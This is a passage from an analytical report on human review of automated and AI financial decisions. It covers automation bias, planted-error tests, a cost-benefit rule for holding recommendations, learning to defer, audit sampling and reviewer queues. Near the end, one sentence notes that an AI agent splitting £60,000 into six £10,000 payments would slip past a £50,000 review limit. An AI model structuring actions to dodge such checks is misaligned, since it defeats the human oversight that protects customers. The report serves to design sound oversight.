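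The explanations also gave people false confidence. Among those who saw some of the algorithm's reasoning, 76% to 78% felt confident about challenging a wrong decision, compared with 72% of those who saw only the available data. They were also more likely to say they had enough information. A firm that chose the explanation its customers said they preferred could easily make them worse at finding errors.

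Züger and colleagues note that in a later case, C-203/22, the CJEU ruled that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used in an automated decision and how. Applicants have a strong claim to that information, especially if they want to correct a false fact. But the required information resembles the explanations that made people worse at noticing bad reasoning, so lenders should test what they send applicants. They could also list the relevant facts that the algorithm did not use.

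The catch rate is the share of wrong cases that a reviewer stops or corrects, and it largely determines whether a review is worth its cost. Across the three errors, participants' average catch rate was 73% with the list of available data and 61% with the exact rule. At least 93% of participants accepted correct decisions, whichever explanation they saw.

Catch rates in real life may well be lower. Participants knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and it made them in three cases out of five. A reviewer who sees one error in every fifty cases has less reason to stay alert. The researchers also judged answers against a simplified model of missed payments, but a real lender might have sensible reasons to refuse a high earner with a recent debt collection account.

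The profile contained all the facts participants needed. An explanation of her portfolio might make the 58-year-old more confident in it without prompting her to mention the £60,000.

### Working conditions at German lenders

Züger and colleagues studied how review works in practice for German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders.

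In the process they describe, software combines the bank's own records with an outside credit score and displays a traffic light. Green means staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear answer. The front-desk adviser then passes the case to a risk analyst, which makes this a system of review by exception.

A strength of this system is the authority it gives staff. The analyst can consider other evidence and decide largely independently of the software. Front-desk staff can also start a manual process when the software can't represent a customer's situation.

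One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment would easily cover the gap, but the software classed him as having no income. Another banker recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave, which staff handled manually because it did not fit the usual process.

In these examples, bankers noticed special circumstances that the software could not take into account, something the two field studies of advisers did not measure. But these are bankers' accounts of their own good judgement, and the study does not report how often this happens or whether the loans were repaid. The circumstances were also fairly easy to notice, because an applicant with no income stands out. The couple whose income is about to fall would look normal and could get a green light.

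Discretion can also work against customers. Another adviser said that colleagues sometimes rejected a sound business customer because the bank had once had a customer default in the same industry. A researcher reported that some lenders refuse a loan because an employee has a bad gut feeling, even if everything looks good on paper. An override based on a severance agreement is much easier to defend, because someone else can check the agreement.

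Missing information is a more common weakness. One banking expert complained that online applications have no free-text field, so customers can't describe anything the form doesn't cover. At a branch, an adviser can help them enter the right information or explain an unusual case. If lenders move more applications online, customers may have to do this themselves without knowing which details matter.

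Some staff also misunderstood the software, calling it AI although managers explained that it followed fixed rules. The difference matters to a reviewer because a rule that treats severance pay as no income will make the same mistake every time, and the bank can fix the rule.

Incentives affect how reviewers use their authority. Züger and colleagues suggest that a bonus for accurate forecasts could make staff more cautious than a bonus for the total amount they lend. Staff who fear serious consequences for a mistake may also be less willing to depart from the software's recommendation. People will probably blame the employee if a loan fails after an override, whereas the employee can blame the software if it gave the loan a green light.

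Time limits what reviewers can do with their authority and information, though Züger and colleagues don't list it as a separate factor. An analyst who has to review 70 files in a seven-hour day has six minutes for each, which rarely leaves time to call the customer. One credit risk expert said experienced staff quickly know where to look. This saves time, but it may lead them to miss unfamiliar problems.

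### Testing the remedies

The Commission and FCA experiments each tested a change that firms could make cheaply and without requiring reviewers to try harder. In the Commission experiment, removing gender and nationality from the AI's data eliminated the overall gender bias, but not the German professionals' preference for Germans. In the FCA experiment, leaving the exact rule out of the combined explanation raised the catch rate by 12 percentage points when the algorithm relied on one fact, and by 5 points when it did not use relevant facts.

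Another possible remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's rating. The bankers in the German savings bank experiment did this, and their final recommendations were no more accurate than the AI's. Since every banker judged first, the experiment can't show whether this was better than seeing the rating from the start.

Recording reviewers' own judgements before they see the AI's answer also shows how the AI changes their decisions. Suppose reviewers are right in 70 of 100 cases on their own. After they see the AI's answer, they correct ten of their mistakes but change four right answers to wrong ones, so they finish with 76 right. A firm that recorded only the final decisions would not know about the four cases in which the AI misled them. However, reviewers have to make two judgements for every case.

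Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, letting them record why they overrode the AI, and monitoring the results. These measures address both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because they would reveal bad advice that reviewers accepted as well as good advice that they rejected. The researchers did not test these measures.

Firms can also plant known errors among a reviewer's normal cases. If reviewers catch 146 of 200 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 73%, give or take about 6 points. The FCA experiment, which did something similar with consumers, shows why firms should plant several kinds of error. People who saw the list of available data judged 82% of all cases correctly, but about half of them missed the algorithm's failure to consider relevant facts.

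Belton and colleagues used the planted errors only to measure reviewers' performance. A lender could test whether such errors also make reviewers more careful by planting them in the work of a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and telling that half afterwards what they missed. After a few months, it could give both halves the same new set of planted errors and compare their catch rates.

The planted errors must resemble the ones the firm worries about. A false fee in a file tests whether reviewers read the file. To test whether they would catch a problem like the one with the 58-year-old's £60,000, the firm would need someone to play a customer whose form looks normal and who mentions her partner's illness only if the reviewer calls and asks what she might need the money for.

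## Choosing which recommendations to hold: a worked example

A firm can work out which recommendations are worth holding for review if it knows roughly how often its recommendations are unsuitable and how often its reviewers catch the unsuitable ones. The calculation is short, and the main difficulty is choosing the numbers to put into it.

### The rule

Holding a recommendation protects the customer only if it is unsuitable and the reviewer notices. The expected benefit is therefore the chance that the recommendation is unsuitable, times the catch rate, times the harm the customer would otherwise suffer. Against this, the firm has to set the reviewer's time, the customer's wait, and the risk that the reviewer spoils a recommendation that was fine. It should hold a case when

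p × s × H > c + d + (1 − p) × f × W

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the recommendation is unsuitable |
| s | Catch rate |
| H | Harm if an unsuitable recommendation goes through |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's time |
| d | Cost of the delay |
| f | Chance that the reviewer spoils a sound recommendation |
| W | Cost of spoiling it |

If reviewers never spoil sound recommendations, f is zero and the firm should hold any case where p is above (c + d) / (s × H). With £35 for review and delay, a catch rate of 60% and harm of £2,000, the threshold is £35 / £1,200, or about 2.9%.

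The catch rate matters as much as the risk. Holding a case with a 2% chance of being unsuitable and an 80% catch rate has an expected benefit of £32, while holding one with a 3% chance and a 40% catch rate has an expected benefit of £24. A firm that holds whichever cases have the lowest confidence scores will therefore sometimes hold the wrong ones.

When estimating the harm, H, it makes more sense to count only the losses, averaged over everyone who took the risk, than to offset them with other customers' gains. Shares usually rise over time, so customers with too much in shares may on average end up richer than if they had stayed in cash, and a firm that offset the losses could conclude that unsuitable portfolios do no harm. The missing fact cost the 58-year-old with the sick partner £12,600 when shares fell 30%. If a fall like that happened one time in six and she lost nothing otherwise,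 H for her case would be £2,100.

### The reject option and learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this choice for more than fifty years. Software that classifies patterns can have a "reject option", which lets it decline to answer. Chow worked out the best way to use this option in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of Chow's rule, under which the software should reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from rejecting.

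Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2. The software should then answer "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, answer "no" if it is below 20%, and reject anything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the software doesn't need the exact probability, only whether it is above or below each threshold. This helps a financial firm, which will rarely know whether the cases in a group have a 10% or an 18% chance of being unsuitable, but with a threshold of 2.9% should hold them either way.

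Chow's rule is the same as the one above if reviewers are perfect (s = 1 and f = 0). Real reviewers miss errors, often because they trust the software too much or have no time to ask questions. Researchers who study "learning to defer" account for this by training a model to pass cases to a person when the person is likely to do better. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues presented deferral in 2018 as a way to make people and software jointly more accurate and fairer, and Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 how to train the model and its deferral rule together.

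According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), the best rule for deferring is to pass a case to a person when that person's chance of being right is higher than the model's confidence in its own best answer. The paper explains that a person can beat even an ideal model by having information the model lacks. A reviewer gains this advantage by telephoning the 58-year-old, not by reading her form.

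Training such a model on suitability would be hard because the developer needs past cases labeled with the right answers. If earlier reviewers marked files like the 58-year-old's as suitable without calling anyone, the model will learn that those cases don't need human review.

Most of this research comes from other fields. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) tested a fraud detection system that weighted some errors more heavily than others and kept within limits on each analyst's workload. The system reduced total weighted error by an average of 8.4%, but the nine analysts on each team were simulated.

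*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning to defer wastes much of what the person knows, because either the person or the model makes the decision. It proposes that the model request the expert's input and then use it. This seems a good fit for financial advice. An adviser could find out about the £60,000, enter it, and let the software recalculate the portfolio, which would leave the adviser less opportunity to spoil a sound recommendation.

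### 10,000 recommendations a month

All the figures in this example are invented. A firm makes 10,000 recommendations a month, of which 300 are unsuitable, and each unsuitable one does £2,000 of harm. Reviewing a case costs £25 for 20 minutes of a reviewer's time, including overheads, plus £10 for the delay. Reviewers never make a suitable recommendation worse.

The firm can review every recommendation or only the 1,000 that set off a trigger, which include 180 of the 300 unsuitable ones. Reviewers catch 60% of the unsuitable recommendations they read when they review everything, and 80% when they review only the flagged ones, because they know from the trigger where to look.

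| | Review of every case | Review of flagged cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £350,000 | £35,000 |
| Unsuitable recommendations stopped | 180 | 144 |
| Harm prevented | £360,000 | £288,000 |
| Harm prevented minus cost | £10,000 | £253,000 |
| Unsuitable recommendations that reach customers | 120 | 156 |

Reviewing every recommendation only just pays for itself, because the average case has a 3% chance of being unsuitable and the break-even threshold is 2.9%. Flagged cases have an 18% chance, so reviewing one has an expected benefit of £288. The other 9,000 have a 1.3% chance, so reviewing one at a 60% catch rate would cost £35 and have an expected benefit of £16.

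The 3% is in a realistic range. The FCA's *Assessing Suitability Review*, published in 2017, examined 1,142 pieces of advice from 656 firms and found that 4.3% were unsuitable and another 2.5% unclear. Human advisers gave that advice, so an automated service could do better or worse.

The other figures vary widely between products. Thousands of steelworkers gave up guaranteed pensions from the British Steel Pension Scheme for a lump sum, many of them on bad advice. In its 2022 consultation on compensating them, the FCA assumed that reviewing one file would cost £1,000, based on what consultants charged. It estimated that 46% of the advice was unsuitable, with a margin of error from 37% to 54%, and that the average loss was about £60,000.

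At a 60% catch rate, a £1,000 review before the transfer would have had an expected benefit of £16,560. Even a reviewer who caught only one bad case in 25 would have been worth paying. The FCA later lowered its estimate of the average payout to £45,000 because annuities had become cheaper, according to Financial Reporter's *Over 1,000 former BSPS members to receive redress under FCA scheme*, but that doesn't change the conclusion.

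### Who is left unprotected

In the invented example, the cheaper policy leaves 36 more customers with an unsuitable recommendation. An economist might reply that the firm could use the savings to compensate everyone who received one. Paying £2,000 to each of these 156 customers would bring the firm's total bill to £347,000, which is less than the £350,000 it costs to review every case, even before any compensation.

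The firm doesn't know which customers received unsuitable recommendations, and many of those customers don't know either. The FCA estimated in 2022 that only around 10% of the steelworkers who received advice had complained, and noted that some might not realise the advice was unsuitable. If a tenth of the 156 complained, about 140 would get nothing.

Of the 156, reviewers saw 36 and missed the problem. The other 120 set off no trigger, mostly because their answers were complete and consistent, like the 58-year-old's. The problems missed under the cheaper policy therefore mainly affect people whose circumstances the form doesn't cover, and they would affect the same kind of people every month.

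Reviewing every recommendation might not help these 120 people much. A 60% catch rate could mean reviewers catch 60% of every kind of error, and would find 72 of the 120. It could also mean they catch all 180 errors visible in the file and none of the 120 that aren't, since 180 out of 300 is also 60%. If reviewers only read files, the second is closer to the truth, and the firm would spend £350,000 and still miss every customer like the 58-year-old.

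A better question on the form could do more. Suppose the firm asks everyone whether they expect to need a large part of the money within five years, and an extra 800 people say yes, including 90 of the 120. Reviewing them costs £28,000 and, at an 80% catch rate, protects 72 more customers. Reviewing all 9,000 unflagged cases would cost £315,000 and protect at most the same number.

### What a random sample adds

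The calculation so far relies on knowing that 300 recommendations are unsuitable. A real firm would know only about the 144 that its reviewers stopped, and might well think it was catching nearly all the unsuitable ones.

Suppose the firm also reviews a random 5% of the 9,000 unflagged cases. These 450 reviews cost £15,750 and include about six unsuitable recommendations. Stopping all six would prevent £12,000 of harm, which is less than the reviews cost. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how many unsuitable recommendations the triggers miss. Multiplying six by 20 gives about 120 a month.

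One month's estimate is rough, because finding six unsuitable recommendations in the sample is consistent with anything from about 45 to 260 among the 9,000. After a year, the firm would have sampled 5,400 cases and found about 72, which narrows the range to between 95 and 150 a month. These figures assume that reviewers find every unsuitable case in the sample. If they find only 60%, the firm will estimate 72 a month instead of 120, unless it corrects for the cases they miss.

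Life insurers have used this method for years. In accelerated underwriting, an insurer lets some applicants skip the blood tests and medical exam, but still sends a random few of them through the full process. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* (2026) calls these cases "a measurement tool, not a risk protection tool". The reinsurer reports that in 2025 insurers did this for about 5% of eligible applications for cover of $500,000 or more. It advises picking several hundred to 1,000 cases a year from those the software would have accepted.

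That might be too few for a financial firm. *Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) collected audits of more than 33,000 people from 30 insurance programmes. In 19% of cases, the audit put the applicant in a different risk class from the quick process. If only 1.3% of cases are wrong, a sample of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, and the firm could say only that it was missing roughly 60 to 200 people a month.

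The insurance audits also show that a check can reveal more when it brings in new information. Forty percent of the applicants who turned out to use tobacco had not disclosed it. Random laboratory tests before the decision found more undisclosed use than later checks of medical records did, probably because the tests look for traces of nicotine, while a doctor may not know that a patient smokes. A financial firm can get this kind of new information by talking to the customer.

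Seeman and Herzog add that audits aimed at suspicious cases are less useful for measurement, because those cases are more likely to be wrong. Random samples are also biased if people can leave them. On average, about 10% of applicants withdrew when an insurer selected them for full underwriting. A financial firm should likewise keep track of customers who don't answer the phone, since someone caring for a sick partner may be harder to reach.

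Sampling also matters for systems that learn when to defer to experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that learns from experts' reviews how reliable its confidence levels are. Nobody checks the answers it releases, so if early luck makes a confidence level look reliable, the model may stop sending those cases to experts and never correct the mistake. The paper's solution is to treat each level as unreliable until enough reviews show otherwise. Seeman and Herzog similarly advise insurers to audit a large share of cases at first, perhaps all of them, and reduce that share as the results come in.

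### Changing the assumptions

The table shows the harm prevented minus the cost when one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption | Review of every case | Review of flagged cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | +£10,000 | +£253,000 |
| Catch rates 20 points lower | −£110,000 | +£181,000 |
| Harm of £1,000 | −£170,000 | +£109,000 |
| Harm of £10,000 | +£1,450,000 | +£1,405,000 |
| Reviewers spoil 5% of sound recommendations, at £500 each | −£232,500 | +£232,500 |

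Reviewing only flagged cases is worthwhile in every row, but whether it is worth reviewing everything depends heavily on the assumptions, especially the harm. If reviewers can catch 60% of the errors in unflagged cases, reviewing those cases too is worthwhile once the harm is above £4,375. It would not be worthwhile at the £2,100 estimated for the 58-year-old's case, which allows for the chance that shares don't fall, but it would be for a product where the average harm was £10,000. A firm should therefore do this calculation separately for each product, because an average of £2,000 could combine savings accounts where mistakes cost £50 with investments where they cost £10,000.

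A firm that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will miss the sound recommendations they spoil. In the FCA's experiment with loan decisions, up to 7% of people rejected a correct decision, so a 5% spoil rate is not extreme. A 5% rate raises the threshold for holding a case from 2.9% to 4.9% when reviewers catch 60% of errors. The effect is largest when a firm reviews everything, because 9,700 of the 10,000 cases are sound and reviewers could spoil any of them.

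### Reviewers' time

At 20 minutes a case, reviewing every case takes 3,333 hours a month and reviewing only the flagged cases takes 333. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for this work, the firm needs 28 reviewers to check every case or three to check the flagged ones. Some industries refer many more cases than the one in ten assumed here. *Accelerated Underwriting Could Close The Life Insurance Gap*, an undated InsuranceNewsNet article, quotes an estimate that even fairly aggressive life insurers still send about 60% of applicants through the traditional process.

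Three reviewers have 360 hours between them, so the flagged cases keep them busy 93% of the time. That looks efficient, but it will produce long waits. Cases arrive unevenly, and a team with little spare time can't catch up after a busy morning. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to the review of AI's work:

average wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × t

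Here u is the share of the reviewers' time spent on cases, t is the average time per case, and v measures how much case times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). The table applies the formula to one reviewer whose cases average 20 minutes. In the last column, nine cases in ten take 10 minutes, and the tenth takes 110 minutes because it needs a long phone call.

| Share of time in use | Wait if every case takes 20 minutes | Wait if one case in ten needs a long call |
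|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 95% | 3.2 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 99% | 16.5 hours | 53.6 hours |

These are working hours, so the last figure is more than seven days for someone who works seven hours a day. The calls that uncover missing facts lengthen the queue even when the average time stays the same, so a manager who wants to shorten the queue will be tempted to discourage those calls.

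At 100%, the queue never settles. The invented firm would reach that level with only 80 more flagged cases a month, and beyond that the backlog would keep growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases the team completes in a given time. With 540 cases waiting and 1,080 completed a month, the average wait is half a month.

Wang and Rachev argue in *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) that much of the research on deferral wrongly treats the cost of a review as fixed. Each case a firm adds to the queue delays all the cases behind it, so d rises as the team gets busier. In their model, the firm should hold only riskier cases when d rises. It should hold more cases if the software becomes less reliable, but if reliability falls far enough, no policy can keep both the error rate and the queue under control.

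Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar conclusion about reviewers. In their model, a reviewer checks a draft only if its risk is above the cost of her time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the loss, which is almost the same threshold as (c + d) / (s × H). In one of their calculations, as risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, and reviewers spend less time on the drafts they check. Scrutiny therefore falls when customers need it most, even though every reviewer behaves sensibly. This result comes from a model, not from observing real reviewers, but it would be surprising if people under pressure did the opposite.

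*Flow-by-Flow* recommends setting a fixed limit on total review time and leaving the remaining cases in the queue, so that reviewers don't start skimming. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that tolerates more errors when reviewers are short of time, so that fewer cases reach them. A fixed limit seems better for most investments, because managers can see a growing queue but not an unsuitable portfolio that went through on a busy day.

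Hiring another reviewer may be better still. A fourth person would cost the invented firm about £9,000 a month and reduce the share of reviewers' time in use to 69%. If pressure on the original three would otherwise reduce their catch rate from 80% to 50%, the hire would prevent £108,000 of harm to customers.

### When waiting does the harm

For most investments a few days' delay costs little, but £10 can be far too low for d, partly because some customers give up while they wait. According to the InsuranceNewsNet article, 20% to 25% of applicants drop out during the 30 to 40 days of traditional life insurance underwriting. If a sound recommendation is worth £500 to a customer, a wait that makes 2% of customers give up costs an average of £10 a case, and one that makes 20% give up costs £100. Raising d to £100 raises the threshold for holding a case with an 80% catch rate from 2.2% to 7.8%.

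Deadlines can make d larger again. A recommendation to use up this year's tax-free investment allowance is worthless if it is still in the queue when the tax year ends on 5 April. Someone who asks on Friday how to deal with a creditor who is going to court on Monday may be better off with a slightly flawed answer that day than a perfect one the following week.

Urgent cases still need review. The steelworkers had limited time to decide what to do with their pensions, and the FCA thought the pressure might have affected their decisions, though it couldn't say how much. Urgency can therefore raise the chance of a bad recommendation as well as the harm from delay. A sensible firm would review the cases with the nearest deadlines first. It could also split the answer, giving the customer in debt the court's contact details and the number of a free debt adviser immediately, while a reviewer checks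 the suggestion that she take out a new loan to pay off the old ones.

### Ruinous losses and fixed rules

An average harm of £2,000 could mean that all 300 customers lose £2,000, or that 290 lose £1,000 and ten lose £31,000. The rule gives the same result in both cases, and many people would say it shouldn't.

The spread can be very wide. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* reports that an independent expert reviewed 262 customers' advice and found it unsuitable for 166. Of these, 47 were no worse off and received nothing. The other 119 received offers totalling £19.3 million, or about £162,000 each. The average over all 166 would be about £116,000, which doesn't describe either group.

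A firm could keep the rule but give large losses more weight. Economists often measure the value of money by its logarithm, so each further pound lost matters more. For someone with £35,000, losing £31,000 is then about 75 times as bad as losing £1,000, instead of 31 times. This helps, but the firm still has to estimate p, and it will have the least experience of rare and drastic recommendations. Suppose its software estimates the chance of a £60,000 mistake at 0.05%. With a 60% catch rate, the expected benefit of review is £18, so a £35 review isn't worthwhile. If the true chance is 1%, the expected benefit is £360.

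The usual reply is to set fixed rules that require a person to check certain actions, whatever the software estimates. This fits Mills's view that controls should be stronger when an action is valuable or hard to reverse. A firm might hold every recommendation to give up a guaranteed pension or borrow against a home. Fixed rules are easy to audit, and a busy manager can't quietly relax them by adjusting a threshold.

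Such rules also require more staff and delay customers. If 300 recommendations a month fall under a rule and each takes an hour to check properly, the firm needs two or three more reviewers, and most of the customers will have waited for a check that changed nothing. Any limit in pounds is also somewhat arbitrary. A limit set as a share of the customer's savings works better, because £5,000 is a small investment for some people and all the savings that others have. An AI agent that moves £60,000 in six payments of £10,000 would not trigger a £50,000 limit unless the firm adds the payments together.

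A rule that held any recommendation to put more than half of a customer's savings into shares would have stopped the 58-year-old's portfolio, even though her answers set off no other trigger. It would also stop many suitable portfolios, so the firm might prefer to apply it only to customers near retirement.

A fixed rule also needs to specify who does the checking. Advisers were involved in about 7,300 of the 7,700 steelworkers' transfers that the FCA counted, yet nearly half the advice was unsuitable. The FCA pointed out that advisers could earn substantial fees by recommending that a client leave the pension scheme. A reviewer who earns the same whether or not the customer goes ahead has less reason to approve an unsuitable transfer.
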